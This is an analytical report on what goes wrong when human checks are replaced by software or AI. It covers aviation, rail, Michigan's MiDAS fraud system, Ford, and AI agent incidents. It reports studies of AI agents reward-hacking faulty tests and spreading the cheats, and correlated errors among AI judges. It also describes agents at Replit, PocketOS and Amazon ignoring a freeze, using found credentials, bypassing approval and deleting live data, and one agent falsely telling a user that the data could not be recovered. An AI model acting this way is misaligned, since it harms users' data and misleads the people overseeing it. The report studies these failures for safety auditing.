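The researchers could not test the strongest version of the manufacturers' argument. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations consulted, but Zon and Roelen repeatedly say they could not estimate how well the proposed systems would work because manufacturers had not supplied the details. A better cockpit might therefore overcome some of the hazards the researchers found.

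EASA wants manufacturers to develop this "Smart Cockpit" technology and prove its benefits on flights with two pilots before anyone considers removing one. This resembles running new invoice software alongside the clerk. Two-pilot flights would test, for example, whether the equipment detects drowsiness while a colleague is there to step in, but not how pilots behave after two hours alone.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck compare several replacements for the second pilot on flights with only one pilot on board, and each has different hazards. A flight attendant trained as a reserve pilot would have to keep up flying skills without flying regularly. An operator on the ground who supervised several flights would depend on a secure radio link and might be bored for hours before suddenly having too much to do. If automation took over, the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land itself whenever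 the pilot fell ill. The pilot would then mostly monitor the automation and occasionally make difficult decisions, much as Bainbridge described. An analyst could not choose between these options using only a list of the second pilot's former tasks.

### Extra work in a job that nobody removed

The Dutch rail simulation shows how automating one job can make another harder. Europe's Rail describes trains that drive themselves between stations while a driver supervises from the cab. Seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers took part in the seven-day simulation of the line between Hoofddorp and Weesp via Schiphol Airport. Traffic controllers set routes and deal with incidents, while network controllers reroute, reschedule or cancel trains.

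Each team worked through two scenarios with ordinary trains, then repeated both with automated trains. In the first scenario, several trains ran six to ten minutes late. In the second, police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. After each session, participants rated their workload from 1 to 7.

| Average workload | Delays, ordinary trains | Delays, automated trains | Disruption, ordinary trains | Disruption, automated trains |
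|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

For the controllers, the increase was statistically significant in the delay scenario but not in the disruption scenario. It probably came from a mismatch between the automated trains and the way Dutch controllers work. When a train is late today, traffic controllers change when its route is set and leave the planned timetable alone. The automated trains follow the planned times, so the network controllers have to change the plan. Controllers also said they needed more help from their software to resolve conflicts between trains.

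The driver was still in the cab, and the extra work appeared in a control room. An auditor might have found that work by asking the controllers what information they would need from an automated train and how they would use it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The study may have understated the increase, because the runs with automated trains always came second and participants said that already knowing the scenarios made them easier. It may also have overstated the increase, because the controllers were new to the system and their software could not yet detect or resolve conflicts automatically. Better software might remove much of the extra work. Europe's Rail treats the results as an early guide to design and considers them unsuitable for a business case.

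### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

An organisation might replace a person who checks an AI model's work with another AI model. The two models may make the same mistakes, which would make the second model's check less valuable than its accuracy suggests.

Researchers have measured how much errors overlap among AI judges, which are models that assess whether an answer is right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

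A judge is most likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when those answers matched their own, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves. This was especially common with models from the judge's own provider.

Choosing a different type of checker may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both made errors in the same places. Some of the overlap could reflect unclear rules or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers, and the data could not separate these causes from shared training.

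Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. The clerk could help the company build such a set before leaving. The company could then test a proposed AI checker on invoices that the clerk correctly held, including those that passed the documented check, to see whether the checker misses the same errors as the payment software.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

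Replacing human reviewers could also change how many errors reach the new checker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code would fail that test, and the only way to pass it was to write code specifically for it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted if the code passed the tests and rejected if it didn't.

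In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference mainly to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Later, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The automatic check had the same fault as the work it was checking, since both counted passing the test as success, and its approval of one cheat led to many more.

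Vaid then tried an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats. 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though the reviewer had nearly always labelled that cheat rejected.

A rough calculation shows why this matters when comparing reviewers. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 problems with faulty tests like these. If 7% cheat and a human reviewer catches 90% of the cheats, seven get through. If 34% cheat and the AI reviewer performs as well as Vaid's, about two get through, so the replacement is still an improvement. But if the AI reviewer catches only 90%, 34 get through. An auditor who assumed the number of cheats would stay the same would expect only seven.

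The effect varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem spread to 30% of agents within three rounds of the first cheat, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would begin in ordinary use. Vaid recommends that developers test agents where they can see one another's graded work, because tests of a single agent would miss this behaviour.

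Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. A warning was much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record, with 82% of agents still cheating. Human reviewers may give such warnings without being required to, as the oncology nurse did when she phoned another ward's manager. If a company replaces those reviewers with software that only accepts or rejects work, it may need to assign someone else to warn others.

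## What happened when organisations removed human checks

Some organisations have actually removed human checks, so an analyst can compare what went wrong with what an audit would probably have listed. The best-documented case is Michigan's unemployment agency. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let software decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The agency later reviewed tens of thousands of those decisions.

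The agency had reasons to want a better process. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis and that the agency came to owe the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. A fair audit of the old process would have needed to count these misses as well as anything the staff caught.

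### How the software found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) followed fixed rules that the agency called logic trees. The steps below come from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants.

1. MiDAS compares a claimant's record with other information, such as the wages employers report, and flags any discrepancy. Staff can also open a case.
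2. It sends the claimant a questionnaire. People who chose online messages have 10 days to reply, and people who chose post have 14.
3. If no reply arrives in time, the rules produce a finding of deliberate fraud. If the claimant does reply, certain multiple-choice answers lead to the same finding, even when the person also says the mistake was unintentional.
4. MiDAS sends notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
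5. If the claimant does not appeal within 30 days, the agency can take the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a case about why she had left her job, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading its letters, but someone who no longer claims benefits has little reason to read them, and her failure to answer was no evidence that she had lied.

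### What staff had done before

The old process depended on people at several points where MiDAS did not.

| Step | Earlier process | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the claimant | The form gave the facts in dispute, warned what silence would mean and let people say they had made a mistake | The form left out the facts and the warning, and offered multiple-choice answers |
| Reading the reply | Staff read handwritten answers | Software matched each choice to a rule |
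| Judging intent | Staff used their discretion | The software had no means of doing this |
| Explaining the finding | Notices gave specific facts | Notices did not explain why the agency thought the person had lied |

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, reported that staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants, and recommended changing that culture. No procedure required this reluctance, but it was probably hidden safety work. It must have prevented some false accusations, though it probably also let some dishonest claimants go. An auditor would have asked which errors the reluctance was preventing before recommending a change.

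CSG suggested that the software propose a decision for an examiner to review, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. However, the agency requested bids for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". In a 2021 ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the state had relied on CSG's expertise to develop that request.

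### Why the review figures do not measure human correction

The state's reviews produced two widely quoted figures. In January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported that reviewers had overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 findings that the software made alone, or 93%. That May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that reviewers had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, or 47.5%. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final results in August.

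| Stage of review | Who had handled the case | Findings reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim | Software and staff | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final | Software and staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The software was often right that a claimant had been overpaid, even when its fraud finding was overturned. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud.

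The gap between 93% and 47.5% is probably not all due to having a person involved. If both groups had started with the same mix of cases, 930 of every 1,000 suspicions would have been false and 70 true. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 47.5% without dropping any real fraud, staff would have had to dismiss about 867 of the 930 false suspicions, or 93%. That is hard to believe, because the court found that staff could apply the same logic trees as the software, and an examiner who followed them would also have found fraud whenever a claimant failed to reply.

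Differences between the cases probably explain much of the gap. The software could close a case by default when nobody answered, whereas the cases it referred to an investigator may have contained more evidence. The agency also reviewed the two groups mostly in different years. The labels for whether a person or the software decided a case are also doubtful. A state witness testified that an examiner had decided the fraud cases against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the computer log showed that the software moved them through their final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

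The reviews also left out the cases that would show human correction most directly, because they covered only findings of fraud. When an examiner read a flagged case and dropped it, there was no finding to review, so the figures did not include the error the examiner had caught, much as hospital incident systems omit near misses.

The figures do show that staff let thousands of errors through. The agency stopped automatic decisions in August 2015 and gave all fraud cases to trained staff, but this may not have restored the old check. A critic quoted in Metro Times said the agency kept applying many of the same abusive standards through individuals. Someone who has to apply the software's rules, like the strict rule-follower in the invoice example, adds little beyond what the rules already catch.

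Two other safeguards worked slowly. The agency's director testified that she had the automatic decisions turned off because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, but by then it had been running for almost two years. The Associated Press reports that appeals judges upheld only 8% of computer-made findings of misrepresentation and dismissed 64%. But most people never appealed. The state's final figures list 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 with no appeal, so judges settled about 7% of the total. An analyst tracing errors forward might have counted the right of appeal as a strong check without asking how many people would use it.

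### Would an audit have exposed the averaged wages?

One rule caused a large share of the errors that staff passed on. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a person's right to benefits depended on weekly earnings. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling available on vLex, describes how MiDAS averaged the quarterly total over every week in the quarter.

Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no earnings for those weeks. The employer correctly reports paying $7,800 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $600 in each of the seven weeks without work.

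Khadija Cole's notice stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, the pattern averaging would produce. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits, plus a penalty four times as large. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during bankruptcy proceedings, so her case illustrates the method but does not show that she was innocent.

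Averaging accounted for about 4,950 (72%) of the 6,872 interim reversals in cases with staff involvement. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. CSG had recommended averaging only where the employer had not responded and the claimant had given no credible information about earnings.

Imagining the process without the examiner would have exposed part of this problem. The analyst would have asked who finds out which weeks the person worked, and seen that nobody would telephone the employer. But the formula was part of the proposed software, so the analyst would have found it only by examining that software. A simple trial would then have been enough to show the formula's flaw. The agency could have applied it to old claims for which it already had weekly wages, and anyone who had started or left a job in the middle of a quarter might have looked like a fraudster.

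The 4,950 reversals also complicate the case for the audit. An analyst who assumed that an examiner would always notice something wrong with averaged wages would have overestimated the examiner's catch probability. Examiners may have lacked the information to do better, since the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says employers often failed to provide weekly figures.

Better foresight might not have prevented the harm. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. According to Carr, a court approved a further $20 million settlement in 2024 for about 3,000 people, after many claimants had lost homes, cars or wages.

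### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford's experience is more recent and much harder to interpret. In June 2026 its executives told reporters that the company had brought in about 350 experienced engineers over three years, partly because automated quality systems had worked less well than it had hoped. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, gives the fullest account of what the company thought had gone wrong.

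Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly expected that giving its AI tools the existing design requirements would lead to a high-quality product. He also said it had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Design requirements are a form of work-as-imagined. They specify what a part should do, but may leave out what an engineer remembers about similar parts that failed in earlier models.

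The engineers now run compulsory weekly reviews to look for likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools. FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* quotes Ford as saying that these engineers are free from daily production schedules. This may matter as much as their experience, because a person with a deadline has less time to question a drawing.

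Ford has admitted relying too much on automation, but it has not said that it dismissed 350 engineers and gave their jobs to software. Many headlines gave that simpler account, including Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. Ford said in a statement, reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Other reports describe many of them as former employees, and The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) more carefully describes the group as "rehired, newly hired, or promoted". It adds that experienced people had left before passing on what they knew, and that Poon was vague about why.

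Ford also kept the automation. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants that inspect details such as hose connections and alert an operator to any fault. Poon said in an interview published by the company in August that AI can pick out one slightly unusual test result among hundreds of complicated traces, which people find very hard (Ghacham, 2026, *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering*). These systems add a check, and a person still acts on the result.

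Ford's quality has improved on one measure, J.D. Power's survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership, where it rose from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026. But nobody can tell how much the engineers contributed, because Ford also reorganised its engineering and quality teams in 2023, set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests. Ford had issued 51 recalls by late June 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. It expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace those it designed earlier, which is plausible but untested.

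The company has not published a list of the faults its automated systems missed, so there is nothing to compare with an audit. Incident databases may not help either. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) classifies the story as background information, because the press reports did not connect the AI's shortcomings to any harm.

### Surveys of employers who rehired

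Surveys suggest that many employers have reversed job cuts they made because of AI, though the companies that paid for the surveys have an interest in the results.

| Sponsor | People surveyed | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | 1,365 hiring managers in Canada | 34% of those who cut roles after adopting AI restored them or added similar ones | Recruitment |
| SHL | 1,029 US and 1,007 UK workers | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said AI had cost them a job and the employer had asked them back | Talent assessment |

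Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* gives the reasons behind the Canadian figure, of which managers could choose several. The two most common, at 38% each, were that AI needed more human oversight than expected and that business had grown. Managers also said that staff had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools (37%), that they missed people's ability to manage relationships (37%), that institutional knowledge had been lost (36%), and that risk or compliance concerns had emerged once nobody was in the role (35%).

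If those percentages refer to managers who restored roles, only about 13% of the managers who had cut jobs (38% of 34%) both restored them and cited the need for oversight. The need for oversight is also an imprecise measure of lost error correction, because it includes checking for new mistakes that the AI introduced. A company that rehires because sales have grown may have lost no safety work.

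Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports on a second Robert Half survey, covering the US and Canada, in which just under a third of managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later rehired for it or a similar one. The article also describes a Swedish financial technology company that rehired customer service staff because customers wanted to deal with people, a reason that again has little to do with catching errors.

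The SHL results are harder to believe. *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that the survey relied on workers' own reports and counted invitations to return, whether or not anyone was rehired. A bigger problem is that 19% of the roughly 160 million employed people in the US would be about 30 million, and it is very unlikely that so many have lost a job to AI and heard from the same employer again. Respondents may have interpreted the question loosely, or the online sample may have been unrepresentative.

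Employers' explanations of job cuts are not always reliable. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, reported by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. AI may never have done some of the jobs that companies later restored.

According to *AI Layoffs Are Backfiring*, on the careers blog CareerMetrics, 23% of organisations that made AI-related layoffs told the software company Orgvue that they had acted on broad expectations about automation, without understanding the jobs task by task. Those employers had skipped the first step of an audit, which is to describe the work.

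### Removals that went well

Successful removals attract less attention because they lead to no lawsuits or refunds, and managers have little reason to announce that their software works. About two-thirds of the Canadian managers who cut roles had not restored them, but this does not show that the replacements worked. Errors may be going unnoticed, as they did for months in Michigan.

Waymo is a clearer success, as its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers. The company replayed moments when safety drivers had taken control and used them to improve the software, which was close to auditing the drivers' work and acting on the results.

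An older example comes from aviation, where large airliners once carried a flight engineer to monitor the engines, fuel and electrical systems. From the 1980s, manufacturers automated most of that monitoring and designed new airliners for two pilots, and accident rates continued to fall. Pilots' unions had warned against removing the third crew member, and those warnings seem to have been largely mistaken, although other safety improvements in the same years could have hidden a small loss of safety.

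Both replacements took over a well-defined monitoring task, and their designers could test them extensively before relying on them. Two pilots also remained in the cockpit to deal with anything the new equipment missed. Michigan's software had to determine whether someone had meant to deceive, but it could not judge intent, and in many cases nobody reviewed the result before the agency demanded money.

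### How these cases would count in a test of the audit

A fair test requires an organisation to write down in advance what would go wrong without the people it removes. None of these organisations is known to have done this, so the middle column of the table is a judgment made with knowledge of the outcome.

| What happened | What an audit would probably have done | Score in a fair test |
|---|---|---|
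| MiDAS treated silence as fraud | Listed it, by asking what happens when nobody replies | Unknown |
| MiDAS could not judge intent | Listed it | Unknown |
| MiDAS averaged quarterly wages | Listed the missing enquiry but not the formula | Unknown |
| MiDAS questioned people who had stopped claiming and no longer read its messages | Missed it | Unknown |
| Ford's automated systems fell short on quality | Impossible to say without a list of the faults | Unknown |
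| Employers restored roles they had cut | Listed some needs for oversight, but not growth in demand | Unknown |
| Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers | Listed collisions that the company then worked to prevent | Unknown, because the software changed |

The method's likely successes in Michigan deserve some scepticism because they were judged in hindsight. The question "what if nobody replies?" seems obvious once people know that silence led to false accusations. The hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses of antibiotics might have found their misses just as obvious afterwards.

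CSG came closest to recording a prediction. In a report written before the agency introduced its new questionnaire, the firm warned that claimants might think the form was voluntary. Anyone who combined that warning with the rule that silence meant fraud could have predicted thousands of false findings. CSG instead advised the agency to emphasise that it could find fraud even when a claimant did not respond. The warning would not count as a hit, because CSG gave a reason why people might not respond but did not predict the false accusations that followed.

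## What reports of AI agent failures show

Michigan's software followed fixed rules and Ford's systems mostly inspected parts, so neither case is good evidence of what goes wrong when an AI agent takes a series of actions by itself. Public databases of AI incidents contain more relevant cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these databases to study how failures change as agents do more on their own.

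### How researchers selected 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University started with 3,754 records from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which both collect public reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. They selected records that named one of 98 agent products, had the tag "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950. They read the linked reports and excluded 255 records that involved no real agent, no actual failure or harm, or no breakdown between the agent and the people around it, leaving 695.

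The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, and 23 were relevant. At that rate, the databases still held about 230 more, so the 695 are roughly three-quarters of the relevant records.

The databases miss incidents too. One has 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six of these appear in both. The formula for comparing two teams' lists of hazards estimates a total of (20 × 16) ÷ 6, or about 53, of which the databases contain 30. The true number of publicly reported incidents could be higher, because both databases rely on the press and probably miss the same obscure cases. It could also be lower, because an incident in both databases may have "agent" in only one of its titles.

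The researchers defined an agent broadly enough to include many chatbots. They classed 453 incidents (65%) as low autonomy, meaning the user took part at each step. In the other 242 (35%), the agent took the lead while people delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. Two researchers identified 12 kinds of failure in a random sample of 200 incidents and revised the definitions more than sixteen times. They then each coded the same 139 incidents, agreed closely, and divided the rest between them. One incident can involve several kinds of failure.

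| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know that it is an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 |
| People cannot tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| People cannot see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| People cannot easily pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
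| The error is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo the harm or put it right | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| The agent uses permissions beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| People come to depend on the agent in unhealthy ways | 49 | 5 |

All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly a result of their method, because they developed the definitions from a sample of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

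The most striking contrast is that in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, someone could have seen the problem but had no real chance to stop it in time, compared with 1% of the low-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the counts, because these depend on what the press reported and the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent. But the difference is what one would expect if agents can finish a job before anyone looks at it.

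### What people can see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent, as well as on the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report prices, it would have returned a list.

Other incidents show how each of these abilities can fail. A user who asked an agent to tidy a computer desktop could not see which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. Someone who worked on AI alignment at Meta watched an agent mass-delete her email and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had deleted more than 200 messages. Another agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed, and could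 not put them back.

Adding a human approval step may not solve the problem. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent may skip the step, the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, the agent may inherit the approval rights of the person it works for, or people may approve requests without examining them.

An auditor therefore has to specify how quickly the replacement will act, as well as which model it will be. Suppose software replaces the invoice clerk. A colleague may have time to query a fraudulent payment if the software holds every payment to a new bank account for a day, but can only try to recover the money if the software pays at once.

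### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from plain-language instructions. He was making an app for his business-software community and working without a developer.

According to a later account by SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the agent had worked for nine days when it deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters, but SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

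The agent was doing development work, but its commands reached live customer data because the app used one database for both. PulseAugur quotes a Replit announcement that apps had worked this way until then. SaaStr admits that it never imagined development and live data would share a database.

The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not get the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he later learned about AI tools.

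Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. About a week later, Replit (2025) also gave the agent access to the company's documentation. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

The agent did not pause when it found an apparently empty database during a freeze, whereas a human developer would probably have stopped and asked Lemkin about it. The developer might also have set up a separate test database before starting.

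### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to run their bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the following sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

1. The agent is doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it finds that some login credentials do not match.
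2. It tries to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. It looks for a token, a code that gives software access to an account, and finds one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
4. Railway accepts the token and deletes the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume contains the live database.
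5. Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups disappear as well.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The missing data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

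Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and had contacted lawyers, so he has an interest in stressing their role. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more weight on PocketOS's decision to let the agent access live systems. The two explanations are compatible. Crane had stored a powerful token where the agent could read it, but he says Railway never warned him how powerful it was.

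Part of the account comes from the agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. He calls this a confession. The Verge advises caution about a chatbot's report on itself. This seems right, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the deletion.

The agent did not question what the token could do or ask a colleague before deleting storage. A human developer might also have failed to question the token, since nobody at PocketOS knew that it could delete anything. But a developer would have had less reason to search unrelated files for a token, and would probably have asked Crane before deleting a volume that nobody had mentioned.

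### Amazon's outage and two versions of the cause

In December 2025 an outage interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Decoder summarises that report, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

| | Financial Times, as The Decoder reports it | Amazon |
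|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, in the form of a role with misconfigured permissions |
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer enquiries |
| Role of AI | Amazon's own AI tools contributed | The same problem could arise with any developer tool, or by hand |
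| Second outage | Employees described one involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Kiro could have deleted the environment and the permissions could also have been too broad. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. Both sources have weaknesses, since the newspaper's informants were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro.

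Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But an engineer who knew that customers depended on the live environment would probably have looked for a smaller repair before deleting it.

It seems that no second engineer reviewed the change, so the missing human act was asking a colleague. According to Wang and colleagues, production changes normally needed two people's approval, but Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed that rule. Amazon describes mandatory peer review for production access as a safeguard it added afterwards. It is therefore unclear whether the agent got around an existing rule or the rule did not yet cover this kind of access.

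### Would an audit have exposed these failures?

The table gives a judgment on each case, made in hindsight and on the assumption that an analyst had described a careful developer's work before imagining that developer gone.

| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing human act | Pausing when the database looked empty | Doubting the token's scope and asking before deleting | Getting a colleague's approval |
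| Deleting the human on paper | Would probably have exposed it, by asking who keeps tests away from live data | Would have exposed the missing question, but not the token's scope | Would probably have exposed it, by asking who reviews the agent's changes |
| Observing the work | Might have revealed the shared database | Would have shown developers asking first, but probably not the token's scope | Would probably have shown colleagues reviewing changes |
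| New to the agent | Continuing after eleven warnings | Searching unrelated files for access and using it within seconds | Possibly the choice to delete a whole environment |

Pausing and asking are familiar forms of hidden correction, so an analyst will probably list them. The technical weaknesses that made them necessary are harder to find. Nobody at PocketOS knew how much the token could do, so nobody would have mentioned it in an interview. An observer could have watched the developers for months without seeing anyone use the token to delete a volume. The company could have found out by testing, on a system with no real data, what each stored token could do. An analyst also had to examine the software to discover Michigan's formula for averaging wages.

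The agents' unusual behaviour is a separate problem. Most employees would obey a freeze after one or two warnings, so an analyst imagining the developer's absence would have little reason to expect a replacement that carried on after eleven. Vaid's experiments, in which AI agents copied one another's cheating, present a similar difficulty. An organisation can find such behaviour by testing the proposed agent, but not by studying the person it will replace.

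The remedies in these cases rely less on anyone noticing a problem. Replit separated the databases, and Crane wants deletion to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. With a separate database, the agent in Lemkin's project could have ignored warnings without touching the live records. When a human check is missing, remedies like these often work better than instructions that try to reproduce the person's caution.

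### Who caught the errors in an X-ray experiment

A team of physicists and AI agents recorded errors that somebody caught. Their record is closer to what an auditor needs than a postmortem, which describes errors that got through.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) ran three sessions at a powerful X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map how tiny rods pack together in a film. The sessions totalled more than 50 active hours. One scientist directed a lead agent, which passed work to four specialist agents. One operated the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next, and one produced reports and plots.

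The system saved every message, and an AI model later searched them for corrections and traced who had introduced each error, who first caught it and who reported the fix. The researchers kept a link only if at least two of three further checks by the model supported it. They found 392 corrections and traced 335 of them to an agent's error.

| Errors introduced by | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
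|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist agents | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Of these, caught by the scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
| Lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Of these, caught by the scientist | 12 (23%) | 4 (5%) | 11 (17%) |
| All agents | 77 | 137 | 121 |
| Of these, caught by the scientist | 15 (19%) | 12 (9%) | 26 (21%) |

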